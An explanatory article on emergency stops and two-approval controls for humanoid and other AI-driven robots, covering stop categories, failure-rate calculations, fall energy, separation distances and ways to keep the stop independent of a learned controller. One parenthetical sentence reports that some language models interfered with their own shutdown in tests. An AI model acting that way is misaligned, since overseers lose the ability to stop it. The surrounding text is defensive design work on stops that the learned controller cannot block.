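# Emergency stops and two-approval controls for humanoid and other AI-driven robots, and how they are tested

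## What makes a stop "safety-rated"?

An emergency stop is a control, usually a red button, that lets a person halt a machine when something goes wrong. Machine builders have fitted these buttons for decades, and engineers have established methods for designing them and estimating how often they will fail. These methods suit humanoid and other AI-driven robots less well, because developers train the software that controls their movements on data or in simulation instead of writing it rule by rule, and because some of these robots fall over when the power goes off. Stops end a movement that has become dangerous, while two-approval controls keep a risky movement from starting until two independent sources both permit it. Both grew out of ordinary machine safety and are easiest to understand in a factory robot arm.

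A safety function is a machine function whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury, such as stopping a robot when a person walks into its work area. A stop is "safety-rated" when its designers have shown, by a method set out in a standard, how rarely it will fail to act. Two stops that look alike can therefore differ in whether they are safety-rated. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe a work cell they built at Siemens around a Unitree G1, a small humanoid. A light curtain, or row of light beams, guarded the open side of the cell and reported to a safety controller. The robot also carried a laser sensor that halted it in front of obstacles. Ding and colleagues counted the light curtain as part of a safety function, but not the laser sensor. The sensor may have worked well, but nobody had established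 how often it would fail or whether it was independent of the rest of the robot.

### Normal, protective and emergency stops

The EU's Machinery Regulation requires a machine to have a normal stop control that brings it safely to a complete standstill and then cuts power to the motors. If the work requires the motors to stay powered, the control system must monitor and maintain the standstill. Most machines also need an emergency stop to avert present or imminent danger. It must work at all times and in every operating mode, and it must halt the dangerous process as fast as possible "without creating additional risks", a condition that is hard to meet for a robot that can fall over.

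A safeguard triggers a protective stop automatically. On robot arms from the Danish manufacturer Universal Robots, a person presses the red button to trigger an emergency stop, while a light curtain or laser scanner typically triggers what the company calls a safeguard stop.

The emergency stop is the better known of the two, but the less important. Under the Regulation, it is "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". It depends on somebody seeing the danger, understanding it and reaching the button in time. The light curtain in the Siemens cell responds in 11 milliseconds without anyone having to act.

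*Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer et al., 2019), a handbook from the German accident insurers, describes a paper-cutting guillotine. The operator lines up the stack by hand, directly under the knife, which drops too fast for anyone to pull back. The main safeguards are a two-hand control, which keeps the operator's hands on a pair of buttons during the cut, and a light curtain, which interrupts the cut if anybody else reaches in. The emergency stop is a backup for when those safeguards have failed or someone has defeated them.

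An emergency stop is a back-up measure, which by definition does not need any particular level of reliability. But people press the button when other protections have failed, so it needs to work. Hauke and colleagues conclude that the usual reliability requirements apply to it after all.

### Stop categories

Engineers use the three stop categories of the electrical standard IEC 60204-1 to describe what happens to the power during a stop, regardless of who or what starts it.

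A category 0 stop cuts power to a moving robot arm at once. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and Universal Robots' *Glossary* warns that the arm may leave its programmed path. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered until they bring the arm to rest along its path, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterward so that the motors hold the arm still and work can resume quickly.

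Almost nothing has to work for a category 0 stop to cut the power. A category 1 stop is gentler on the mechanics and leaves the arm where the programmer expected it, but the drives must keep working until the arm has stopped. One ABB controller limits this dependence with a hardware delay that keeps the drives powered for about one second while the motors halt the arm. The power then goes off and the brakes close. Manufacturers also tend to reserve category 0 for faults. Pressing the button on a Techman Robot arm triggers a category 1 stop, as does a disagreement between signals that should match, but any other fault in the function triggers a category 0 stop. A cut wire in the emergency-stop circuit of a Universal Robots arm also triggers a category 0 stop, according to the company's *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces*.

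A given kind of stop has no fixed category. Universal Robots uses category 1 for the emergency stop and category 2 for the safeguard stop. On the robots that ABB's safety manual covers under *Robot stopping functions*, emergency and protective stops can each be set to category 0 or 1.

Cutting the power makes an arm safe only if something else holds it up. Hauke and colleagues call for additional measures, for example mechanical brakes, wherever an outside force such as gravity could still move a part. Brakes in the joints can hold up an arm on a fixed base, but locking the joints of a robot in mid-step would not prevent a fall.

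### From the button to the motors

A stop signal passes from a sensor through logic to an output that switches the power. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens reference design with this layout. When someone presses the button in such a system, roughly the following happens.

The button has two contacts, each with its own circuit. Current flows through both circuits while the machine runs, and pressing the button interrupts both. A severed cable also interrupts the current, so a broken wire stops the machine instead of disabling the button unnoticed. An input module compares the two signals and passes them to the safety controller, a computer designed for this job. The controller switches off its outputs, which cuts the current holding two contactors (heavy, electrically operated switches) closed. The contactors are wired in series in the motors' power supply, so either one can cut the power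 alone.

The stop still works after any single fault. If one contactor's contacts weld together after years of switching, it stays closed, but the other contactor still opens and cuts power to the motors. If one contact in the button jams, the other still interrupts its circuit, and the controller triggers the stop.

However, the second channel hides the first fault. If one contactor welds shut, the other still stops the machine, so nobody notices that only one contactor can now stop the arm. Eventually that one may weld too. Designers therefore add an auxiliary contact that moves with the main contacts of each contactor, so the controller can check that both contactors have opened and block the restart if one has not. At the input, a mismatch between the two signals reveals a bad contact or wire. A welded contactor can be detected only when it is switched, so the contactors must be switched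 periodically, either by a person or automatically. Hauke and colleagues report a minimum of once a month for the highest level of reliability and once a year for the level below.

ISO 13849-1, the main standard for safety-related machine controls, sorts these layouts into "Categories" of its own, which unfortunately have nothing to do with stop categories 0 to 2:

- Categories B and 1 have a single channel, and one fault can disable the function.
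- Category 2 adds automatic tests to the single channel. The tests must run at least 100 times as often as the function has to act, or at the very moment it has to act and fast enough to prevent harm.
- Categories 3 and 4 survive any single fault. Category 4 also has to detect the fault before the next time the function has to act, or else survive an accumulation of faults.

Two copies of a program running on one processor generally do not count as two channels in this sense, because a single hardware fault can disable both.

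### Latching and reset

The danger may remain after the machine has stopped, so the emergency-stop button latches. It stays pressed, and the stop command stays active, until someone deliberately releases it. Under the Machinery Regulation, releasing the button must not restart the machine and may only permit a restart. Techman Robot's manual instructs users to confirm that no hazard remains before they release the button. In the Siemens cell, the operator must release the button or clear the light curtain, then acknowledge the stop on a control panel, before the humanoid may move again.

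Protective stops vary more in how the robot restarts. A Universal Robots arm can resume automatically after a safeguard stop or wait for a manual reset. Automatic restart is reasonable if a person can only reach through the light curtain that triggers the stop, but dangerous if a person can walk through it and stand undetected on the other side.

Workers may also cheat by wedging down the reset button when they are tired of pressing it. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary by the German accident insurers' association, the standard's current edition makes clear that a manual reset needs a monitored change of signal. A wedged button gives a constant signal, so the machine stays stopped.

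### How rare is rare enough?

Even a well-monitored chain will eventually fail. The standards express how often by the dangerous failure rate (PFH), which is the probability per hour that the function fails in a way that would prevent it from acting when needed. Failures that stop the machine for no reason do not count. DGUV notes that since 2023 the standard has described PFH as an average frequency, with no technical change.

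ISO 13849-1 divides the rates into five performance levels (PL), from a, the weakest, to e. A parallel standard, IEC 62061, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 3. For the three upper performance levels the bands are:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Comparable SIL | One failure at the upper limit per |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL c | 1 to 3 in a million | SIL 1 | 38 years of continuous running |
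| PL d | 0.1 to 1 in a million | SIL 2 | 114 years |
| PL e | 0.01 to 0.1 in a million | SIL 3 | 1,142 years |

The level a function needs depends on how serious the injury would be if it failed, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could get out of the way. The guillotine scores worst on all three and needs PL e. If the operator had a realistic chance of pulling back, PL d would be enough.

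The designer calculates the rate by combining the mean time to dangerous failure of each part, which comes from the manufacturer or a database. Outside Category 4, the standard caps the mean time for a channel at 100 years, however good the parts. That is 876,000 hours, so the best single channel has a rate of 1 / 876,000, or about 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. This is just above the limit for PL d, so a stop without tests or a second channel can reach PL c at most.

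A second channel helps enormously, at least on paper. Suppose that both channels are this good, that they fail independently, and that a yearly test finds every fault. The function is lost only if both channels fail within the same year. In a simplified calculation, with λ for the rate of one channel and T for the 8,760 hours between tests, this happens at a rate of about

λ² × T = (1.14 × 10⁻⁶)² × 8,760 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour,

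which is a hundred times better than one channel.

This calculation depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that the test finds every fault. Real tests miss some, so the standard requires a figure for diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that the tests detect. Coverage below 60% counts as none, and coverage of 99% or more counts as high.

The other assumption is that the two channels fail independently. Common-cause failures violate it because one event disables both channels at once. Hauke and colleagues give the example of a voltage surge that hits two controllers on the same supply. Engineers write the share of such failures as β and add β × λ to the rate. At β = 2% this adds 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, about twice what the independent failures contribute, and the total is still within PL e. At β = 10% it adds 1.14 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the function drops to PL d. More frequent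 testing would not bring it back to PL e. With a β of 10%, the second channel can cut the failure rate by at most a factor of ten, and Hauke and colleagues regard the benefit of redundancy as almost completely gone.

β is also the number engineers know least about. ISO 13849-1 replaces it with a checklist of eight measures worth a total of 100 points, including separate cable routes (15 points) and different technologies in the two channels (20 points). A design needs 65 points to pass, which the standard equates with a β of 2%.

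For the Siemens reference design, Ding and colleagues report a total of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour: 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ for the button, 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ for the controller with its input and output modules, and 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ for the two contactors. This is well within the limit for PL e. The IEC 62061 method, with a β of 10%, gives 12.4 × 10⁻⁹ for the same hardware. The rating does not change, but the difference is a fair indication of how far the exact figures can be trusted. These methods generally assume that parts fail at a constant rate throughout their working life. A draft of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a new technical report on calculating the rate, left users to verify that this assumption holds for their system.

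### What the levels mean for a fleet

A fleet of 10,000 robots that each run for 4,000 hours a year would accumulate 40 million hours annually. If their stop function is exactly at the limit of PL d, one dangerous failure per million hours, the fleet would have 40 dangerous failures a year. At the limit of PL e, it would have 4.

This does not mean 40 injuries. A dead stop function injures someone only if a person needs it before anyone finds the fault. How often this happens depends on the testing. Suppose that each robot has to make a protective stop once in 100 hours on average, and that a test at the start of every eight-hour shift finds any fault. A failure then goes unnoticed for about four hours, and the chance that somebody needs the stop in that time is about 4%. Of the 40 failures, one or two would meet a person in danger. With one test a year, nearly all 40 would. (Even then, some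 of these people would step aside or reach a second safeguard.)

The 40 failures are also only the random ones, from parts that break or wear out. The calculation leaves out mistakes in the design.

### Software, and learned controllers

Software fails because of errors that are present from the first day, not because it wears out. An error does its damage when the right circumstances arise. Hauke and colleagues cite figures of about 25 errors per 1,000 lines for normal software and two or three for well-written software. ISO 13849-1 prescribes how to develop safety-related software, with a written specification, reviews, and tests at each stage, and its requirements are stricter at higher performance levels. It does not convert software errors into a failure rate.

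A learned controller is software that developers have trained, on data or in simulation, to produce a robot's movements. One common type is a walking policy, a neural network that turns readings such as joint angles and body tilt into commands for the leg motors many times a second. Developers train it by trial and error on simulated robots, rewarding it for staying upright and moving as commanded. Another type turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the box on the shelf" into arm movements.

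An engineer can use the parts list of the computer that runs a learned controller to estimate how often its memory or processor will fail. But the controller itself consists of numbers set by training, often millions of them, which do not age and have no published mean time to dangerous failure. Whether the robot stumbles depends on the floor, the load, any shove it has just received, and how closely these conditions resemble its training. Engineers could count stumbles per hour, but the rate would hold only for the conditions they tested. Adding a second copy of the same network does not help the way adding a second contactor does, because both copies make the same mistake when given the same inputs. This is a common-cause failure, and it extends to every other robot in the fleet that runs the same network.

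The standard's method for ordinary software is also hard to apply to a trained network, which has no written rules for a reviewer to check line by line. According to DGUV, the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 contains no specific requirements for software that uses AI.

In an ordinary machine this need not matter much, because the safety channel (the sensors, logic and switches that carry out the stop) can cut the power whatever the rest of the software is doing. In the Siemens cell, the last step of the stop depended on a wireless link and the robot's own balancing software instead of contactors, the switches that cut the power. Ding and colleagues measured stopping times between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds for this arrangement, but could not give a dangerous failure rate.

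## Why can a walking robot not simply be switched off?

When the power is cut, brakes hold a robot arm in place, but a humanoid falls over. Ding and colleagues therefore kept the G1's motors on after a stop so that it could balance and stay on its feet.

A machine without power stays up as long as its centre of mass is above its support polygon, the patch of floor that its points of contact enclose. A cart on four wheels has a large support polygon and a low centre of mass, so switching it off does no harm. A humanoid's support polygon covers only its soles and the gap between them when both feet are down, and a single sole in mid-step. Its centre of mass is nearly a metre up, so a slight lean carries it past the polygon's edge. The motors have to correct such leans all the time, even when the robot seems to be standing still.

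Locking the joints does not reliably prevent a fall. The robot would stay upright in some locked poses, but a study group on humanoid standards at the engineers' association IEEE (2025) concluded that designers must assume it will not.

A safe state is the condition a machine must reach and hold after a stop. A robot arm with closed brakes is in a safe state and can stay there for days. A humanoid standing in balance is in an active safe state, which lasts only while its power and control software keep working. Engineers know how to certify a stop that ends with the power off, because most machines are harmless without power, but they have no established way to certify one that ends with software holding the machine up. Ding and colleagues call this problem the "fail-passive gap".

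A program also has to carry out the stop. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid's emergency stop as a switch to a fallback controller, a separate control program that keeps the robot balanced and brings it to a safe end position. The Siemens cell instead relied on the robot's ordinary walking policy, so the software that had been moving the robot also had to stop it.

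### How much energy a fall releases

Suppose that a humanoid with a mass of 65 kg falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.7 m. Gravity then releases

E = m × g × h = 65 × 9.81 × 0.7 ≈ 446 joules,

as much as a 20 kg sack that falls from 2.3 m. If the robot were 1.7 m tall and toppled like a stiff pole, its head would reach the floor at about 6 metres per second. With limp joints it would crumple instead, and the head would probably land more slowly.

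A bystander would take only part of this energy, and the severity of any injury would depend on which part of the robot hit which part of the body. Standards set limits for contact between people and robot arms, but according to IEEE, nobody knows yet what the limits should be for humanoids, which have a different shape and many more surfaces that can hit someone. The 446 joules therefore measure the hazard but cannot be used to predict how severe an injury would be.

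In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2025) warns people who have felt safe next to a half-size humanoid not to expect a full-size one to be as safe. Doubling every length multiplies the mass by eight, and Brooks concludes that the energy grows at least eightfold. The energy of a fall grows sixteenfold, because the centre of mass also drops twice as far.

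Brooks also supplies an argument for cutting the power to a robot that is already falling. When a walking robot becomes unstable, its motors pump energy into the legs to recover. If the recovery fails, the legs swing through the air with that energy and can hit somebody hard. With the power cut, the legs would go limp and would not kick. The objection to switching off is therefore much weaker once the robot can no longer stay on its feet. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, a 2026 paper, proposes a controller that switches to a damped fall when a standing stop looks infeasible.

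A limp fall can also damage the robot. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compares several ways for a G1 to fall. Zero torque in the joints, which is roughly what a power cut produces, led to the highest accelerations and joint forces, with impacts peaking above 400 newtons. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes experiments in which a PM01 humanoid was made to slip, lose power or hit obstacles and fall. Without padding, just one or two hard falls cracked its housings, damaged circuit boards and jammed motors. Neither set of experiments measured harm to people. But if pressing the red button may wreck an expensive robot, staff will probably be slow to press it and will not want to test it every morning.

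### Standing, kneeling or lying down

A humanoid can finish a stop standing, kneeling, sitting or lying down. The table uses the 65 kg robot from above and assumes its centre of mass can still drop 0.3 m when it is kneeling.

| End state | What keeps the robot there | Energy left for a fall | What it takes to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Motors and balancing software | About 446 J | Finishing the current step, sometimes one or two more |
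| Kneeling or sitting | The floor, with brakes to keep the upper body from slumping | About 190 J | Bending down under power, with free floor around the robot |
| Lying down | The floor | Almost none | Lowering the whole body, with free floor as long as the robot |

Standing still is the quickest stopped position for the robot to reach. This is probably what matters most for someone who has just walked through a light curtain, because it stops the robot from coming towards them soonest. However, the robot can still fall on them while it is standing.

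Lying down removes that danger, and the power can then stay off. But the robot has to make its largest movement to get there, when a person may be close by, and whatever it was carrying comes down with it. Kneeling is a compromise that leaves less than half the energy and needs less room. With both knees and the feet on the floor, the pose can be stable without power.

The best end state also depends on the reason for the stop. A robot with a failing balance sensor or a nearly empty battery should get down while it still can, but one standing over a person should stay standing. A designer could combine the two by having the robot halt on its feet, wait until the area is clear, then kneel and switch off.

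IEEE sketches a scale for what a robot does after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. At level 0 the power goes off, and at level 1 brakes absorb the robot's energy. A level 2 robot curls up to make itself smaller, regardless of what is around it. A level 3 robot senses its surroundings and plans the safest way down, and a variant of this level keeps enough power in reserve to finish the movement if the main supply fails. A level 4 robot always moves so that a power failure would not endanger anybody, for example by leaning so that it would collapse away from a person.

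Levels 2 and 3 need working motors and software after something has gone wrong. Level 4 avoids this by having the robot constantly prepare for a failure. This is appealing when one person is in the room, but a robot surrounded by people has no harmless direction to fall.

Under the usual definitions, a stop that leaves the robot standing is category 2, because the power stays on. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their stop to category 1, but they leave the classification open until someone establishes how the G1 stops internally and whether it ever removes the power.

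### Stopping in mid-step

The red button can go down at any moment of the robot's stride, and the moment makes a difference. Engineers often explain this with a simple model in which the whole mass of the robot sits at one point, at a constant height h above the floor. The feet push against the floor, and the push has a centre, which the robot can move around under its soles. If the mass is ahead of this centre, gravity tips it further forward. If the mass is behind the centre, it slows down. To stop, a robot that is moving forward must therefore push from a point ahead of its centre of mass. For a robot that moves at speed v, the right distance ahead is

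d = v × √(h / g).

The capture point is the place on the floor where a walking robot must put its weight to come to a stop. If it puts its weight closer than this, its centre of mass passes over that spot and keeps moving. The distance from the centre of mass to the capture point, measured along the floor, is the robot's speed multiplied by √(h/g), where h is the height of the centre of mass and g is gravitational acceleration. For a centre of mass 0.9 m up, the square root is about 0.3 seconds, so the capture point is 9 cm ahead at 0.3 metres per second and 30 cm ahead at 1 metre per second.

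*Data Driven Computational Model for Bipedal Walking and Push Recovery* (2017) uses the capture point to determine how many steps a robot needs to stop. If the capture point is within the area that the feet already cover, the robot can stop without another step. If the next step can reach it, one step is enough. Otherwise the robot needs at least two, if it can stop at all. For example, if the toes reach 15 cm ahead of the centre of mass, the robot in this model can stop without stepping only at speeds up to about 0.5 metres per second.

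When one foot is in the air, the robot has only one sole on the floor to balance on, and its body is usually tipping sideways towards the raised foot. Freezing in this position would generally make it fall, so it has to put the foot down in a suitable place before it can come to rest. If a step takes half a second and the stop command arrives just after the foot has left the floor, most of that half second passes before the robot has both feet down.

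Researchers were working on how to stop a walking robot long before robots learned to walk by trial and error in simulation. In *Emergency stop algorithm for walking humanoid robots*, Morisawa, Kajita and colleagues (2005) divided the stop into four phases and tried the method on the humanoid HRP-2. If one foot was raised when the stop command came, their program used the speed of the swinging leg and the position of the centre of mass to calculate when and where to land that foot. If both feet were down, it calculated how far the body still had to travel. In *Emergent stop for humanoid robots*, Tanaka, Takubo and colleagues (2006) changed the robot's planned gait by an amount that depended on when the stop command came.

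The same model shows why a robot can brake too hard. The mass slows down at a rate of g / h times its distance behind the centre of the push, and that centre cannot move beyond the toes. With 15 cm to the toes, the limit is

9.81 / 0.9 × 0.15 ≈ 1.6 metres per second squared,

about a fifth of what a car manages on a dry road. If the legs try to brake harder, the heels lift and the robot pivots over its toes. For most machines a faster stop is a safer stop. For a humanoid this holds only up to the point where the stop itself knocks it over, as Ding and colleagues point out.

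A robot can brake somewhat harder by bending at the hips or swinging its arms, as people do, but these movements can hit a bystander. IEEE notes that they are hard to reconcile with the usual rule in safety standards that a stop must not introduce new hazards. Someone will have to decide how much arm-swinging is acceptable to prevent a fall.

### What the Siemens researchers built and tested

In the Siemens cell, the G1 walked between two stations along a conveyor, picked up a one-inch cube and dropped it. The conveyor closed off most of the workspace, which measured about 3 m by 1.5 m.

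Ding and colleagues used certified industrial parts for everything from the light curtain and the red button to the safety controller. Because the robot walks around, the controller sent its command by radio, using PROFIsafe, a protocol that does not depend on the radio link being reliable. Every message carries a sequence number and a checksum, which expose lost or corrupted messages. The receiver also runs a watchdog timer, and if no valid message arrives within 192 milliseconds, the receiver acts as if it had received a stop command. A broken radio link therefore stops the robot, much as a severed cable stops a machine with a wired button.

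The certified part of the chain ends at the robot. The receiver was a software version of an industrial controller, running alongside the walking policy on the G1's own Linux computer, which is ordinary commercial hardware with no safety rating. Ding and colleagues put the receiver there so that a standard industrial interface would connect directly to the manufacturer's balancing software. Replacing the computer with a safety-rated one would make the command arrive dependably, but the walking policy would still have to carry it out.

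In the Siemens reference chain, the button and controller account for 5.9 of the 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours. A humanoid cell can use similar parts up to that point, but nobody has a failure rate for the radio link, unrated computer and balancing policy that take the place of the contactors. They could easily dominate the total. If the policy failed to bring the robot to a standstill just once in 10,000 hours, its rate would be about 17,000 times that of the button and controller together. (The reference figures apply to the parts in that design. Ding and colleagues have not yet done the calculation for their own cell.)

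More data may not fix this, because a failure rate per hour describes balance poorly. The IEEE study group argues that a robot's chance of staying upright depends on what it is doing and where, and that it can fall even when every part works as designed. A contactor that has opened reliably for ten years will very likely open tomorrow, but a robot that has stopped without falling on a dry floor may still fall on a wet one. The group compares the problem to self-driving cars, for which engineers analyse dangerous situations that arise without any malfunction as well as ordinary failures.

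In the tests they report in most detail, Ding and colleagues broke the link between controller and robot while the robot was moving. They did this in four ways, three times each: switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting the antenna, unplugging the network cable behind it, and stopping the safety controller. In all twelve trials the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and never toppled.

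This is a good result for the watchdog, although twelve trials are few. In all of them the failure was outside the robot, and the G1's computer, sensors, motors and walking policy were working. The trials do not cover a crash of the onboard computer, a faulty tilt sensor or an overloaded leg motor. If the ordinary controller fails in a conventional machine, the contactors can still cut the power. The same kind of failure can leave the G1 unable to stop safely, and cutting the power would only make it fall sooner.

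The test plan also included scenarios in which a person or the robot interrupted the light curtain while the robot walked, picked up the cube or dropped it, and scenarios in which someone pressed the red button. Each scenario called for 20 to 30 trials. Ding and colleagues report the range of stopping times, but not how often the robot stayed upright in these scenarios, and they give no breakdown by phase of the step. They leave for a later study how far the robot travels while stopping at different speeds, how often the system stops for no reason, how well it copes with repeated resets, and how many lost messages the watchdog tolerates.

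### How far away people have to stay

A light curtain protects people only if the robot has stopped by the time they reach it. ISO 13855 contains the standard calculation, which Ding and colleagues use in the form

S = K × T + C.

S is the distance between the light curtain and the nearest point of danger. K is a person's approach speed, which is 1,600 mm per second for walking. T is the time from when the beam is broken until the machine stops. C allows for how far someone can reach through the curtain before it reacts. For a curtain that detects objects 30 mm thick, Ding and colleagues' formula gives a C of 128 mm.

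The longest times in their table add up as follows:

| Step | With the measured radio delay | With the watchdog limit |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | 11 ms | 11 ms |
| Input module | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Safety controller | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| Radio link | 39 ms | 192 ms |
| Reception on the robot | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 1,000 ms | 1,000 ms |
| **Total (T)** | **1.12 s** | **1.27 s** |
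| **Distance at walking speed (K × T)** | **1.8 m** | **2.0 m** |

Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, which corresponds to the measured delay. But if the link fails just as somebody walks through the curtain, the robot does not react until the watchdog runs out, so a worst case should include the full 192 milliseconds.

Even 1.27 seconds may be too short. When the link breaks, only the watchdog, reception and standstill times should count, and their maximums add up to 1.21 seconds. Yet the slowest of only twelve trials took 1.3 seconds. The difference is small and may come from the way the researchers timed the start of the outage.

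Most of the stopping distance comes from the time the robot's legs take to stop. Eliminating the radio delay would shorten the distance by about 0.3 m, while having the robot always stop in half a second would shorten it by 0.8 m.

The current edition of the standard dates from November 2024, when ISO (2024) replaced the edition of 2010. The product of walking speed and stopping time is still there, but the rest of the formula has grown. Pilz, in *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives it as

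S = K × T + D_DS + Z.

D_DS replaces C. It now accounts for reaching over and under the curtain as well as through it, as a consultant for the sensor maker Leuze explains in *New guidelines for safer sensor positioning* (Controls, Drives & Automation, 2025). Z covers factors such as measurement error and worn brakes.

For a hazard that moves, the new edition adds another term, S_M, for the distance the machine covers before it stops. If a robot walks at 0.5 metres per second, keeps going for the 0.27 seconds before it reacts, and then slows down evenly over one second, it advances by almost 0.4 m. This brings the separation distance to about 2.4 m before D_DS and Z are added. But the formula in the Pilz guide requires a known and constant deceleration, and a humanoid that first has to finish its step does not slow down evenly.

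Measuring T poses a similar problem. According to Pilz, engineers who measure the stopping time use the highest of ten values. This is sensible for a press or an arm, which stops in much the same way each time. But suppose a humanoid stops most slowly only when the command arrives in a particular tenth of its stride. Ten stops commanded at random moments would have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of missing that tenth, so the tester would have to time the commands to hit it.

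A distance of 2.4 m is large for a workspace of 3 m by 1.5 m. If the open side is a long one, no spot in the cell is that far from it. If it is a short one, the robot could use only the 0.6 m at the far end. The light curtain would therefore have to stand well outside the cell, with empty floor in between. Ding and colleagues say the calculation justifies such an offset, but do not publish a figure for it.

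All this assumes that the robot stays on its feet. ISO excludes "gravity falls" from the standard's scope, so the distance does not protect people from a robot that topples. The IEEE study group describes a safety zone with a radius equal to the robot's height, extended in the direction the robot is moving. It stresses that this illustrates what a rule for humanoids might contain and is not a recommendation. Adding the height of a 1.7 m robot to the 2.4 m would give 4.1 m. Brooks advises people to stay 3 m away from any full-size walking robot, as a rule of thumb.

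Distances like these are feasible around a fixed cell but much harder to keep around a robot that walks through a busy warehouse. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, the technology chief of the safety supplier FORT Robotics argues that light curtains and barriers are also impractical there. Even in a cell, somebody eventually has to go in to free a jammed part. A stopped robot can still fall on that person until it is kneeling, lying down or hanging from an overhead support.

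## How is the stop kept independent of the AI?

The Siemens cell used the same walking policy to move and stop the G1. Designers of safety-rated machines normally keep these two functions separate. A learned controller may therefore propose movements but must not be able to block or delay the stop.

The usual way to achieve this is to make every movement depend on two signals. The learned controller requests torque from the motors, and the safety channel permits it. The permission is a current or a steady stream of messages, which the safety channel can withdraw at any moment and the learned controller cannot replace. To check a design, an engineer can assume that the learned controller always issues the worst possible command, and then work out whether the robot still stops in time. If it does, the reason for the bad command no longer matters. (Some language models have interfered with their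 own shutdown in tests, and the same assumption would cover a robot controller that did so.)

### Cutting the torque

The best place for the stop to act is right next to the motor, because no software comes after it. Each joint motor has a drive, a circuit whose transistors switch current through the windings thousands of times a second. The online compendium *Robot Safety Standards & Functional Safety* describes Safe Torque Off, a function in many industrial drives that disables these transistors. The motor then produces no torque, even if the learned controller keeps sending torque commands. Contactors also remove torque, by disconnecting the power supply, but they are slower and their contacts can weld shut.

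Safe Torque Off amounts to a category 0 stop, so the only stop that a humanoid's learned controller cannot influence also makes the robot fall.

### Limiting speed and position

A learned controller with no access to the stop can still make it ineffective by moving the robot too fast. A wheeled robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 0.25 metres to stop from 1 metre per second, but 1 metre to stop from 2 metres per second. A separation distance calculated for the lower speed is therefore too short to protect people at the higher one.

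A separate safety controller prevents this by comparing the robot's speed and position with fixed limits and triggering a stop when the robot exceeds one. Its readings must not pass through the learned controller's computer, where a fault could hide the excess speed. It needs no information about the task, so its program can be short enough for a reviewer to check line by line. The speed limit must be slightly below the speed used to calculate the separation distance, because the robot may still be accelerating while the safety controller reacts. If the robot accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and the reaction time is 50 milliseconds, the limit must be 0.1 metres per second lower.

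Limits are harder to set for legs. A robot that trips has to swing a foot forward very fast to catch itself. A tight limit on joint speed would stop it during that step, but a limit loose enough to allow the step would also allow a kick.

### Watchdogs

The watchdog in the Siemens cell stopped the robot when radio messages ceased. Designers can put a second watchdog on the learned controller, so that the robot stops if the controller crashes or freezes. This watchdog will not detect bad commands if they arrive on time.

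Watchdogs also let the safety channel share a cable with the learned controller. If traffic from the controller's computer delays the safety messages too long, the watchdog times out and the robot stops.

A watchdog that waits longer causes fewer needless stops but reacts more slowly to a real failure. If a safety controller sends a message every 20 milliseconds and the radio link loses 1% of them at random, a watchdog that trips after two missing messages in a row would stop the robot needlessly about 18 times an hour. One that trips after five would do so about once in six years of continuous running, but would react 60 milliseconds later. Real losses tend to come in bursts, for example when the robot walks behind a steel rack, so needless stops would be more frequent than this. Needless stops reduce a robot arm's output, and a humanoid could also fall each time.

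### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex pattern, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers have verified. The complex controller normally runs the system. A small piece of logic switches between the two, and hands control to the simple one before something goes wrong. On a humanoid, the complex controller would be the learned one and the simple one would be the fallback controller.

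The switch to the simple controller must happen while the robot is in the recoverable set, which contains every state from which that controller can still keep the robot safe. If the logic checks the robot at regular intervals, it may leave the learned controller in charge only if the robot will still be in this set at the next check, whatever the learned controller does until then.

For the wheeled robot, the simple controller just brakes. Suppose that the robot is approaching a wall at speed v = 1 metre per second, can accelerate or brake at a = 2 metres per second squared, and that the logic checks it every t = 0.1 seconds. In the worst case the learned controller accelerates until the next check, and only then does the robot brake. The distance it needs is

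v × t + ½ × a × t² + (v + a × t)² / (2 × a) = 0.10 + 0.01 + 0.36 = 0.47 m.

If the wall is closer than that, the logic switches now.

This calculation uses the strength of the motors and brakes but nothing about how the learned controller works. Developers can therefore retrain that controller without anyone having to verify the rest of the system again, which is the main attraction of Simplex. However, the switch has to be conservative, so the robot gives up its task 0.47 m from the wall although it could still stop in 0.25 m. Designers also need a rule for switching back, or the two controllers may alternate rapidly at the boundary.

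A humanoid's recoverable set depends on the position and speed of every joint, the phase of the step, the load and the floor. This is too complex for a one-line formula, so engineers have to approximate it.

### Correcting commands

A control barrier function allows a robot to correct a command instead of taking control away from the program that issued it. The function gives a number, B, which is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. A filter between the learned controller and the motors lets a command through only if

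dB/dt ≥ −α × B,

where dB/dt is the rate at which B would change and α is a constant that the engineers choose. Far from the edge, B may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. If a command violates the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest command that satisfies it. For a robot with many joints, this is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve hundreds of times a second.

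Suppose a robot must stay 0.5 m away from a person who is standing still. If x is the distance between them in metres, B is x − 0.5. With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at no more than x − 0.5 metres per second. A command to approach at 1 metre per second passes unchanged until the robot is 1.5 m away. The filter halves that speed at 1 m and reduces it to zero at 0.5 m.

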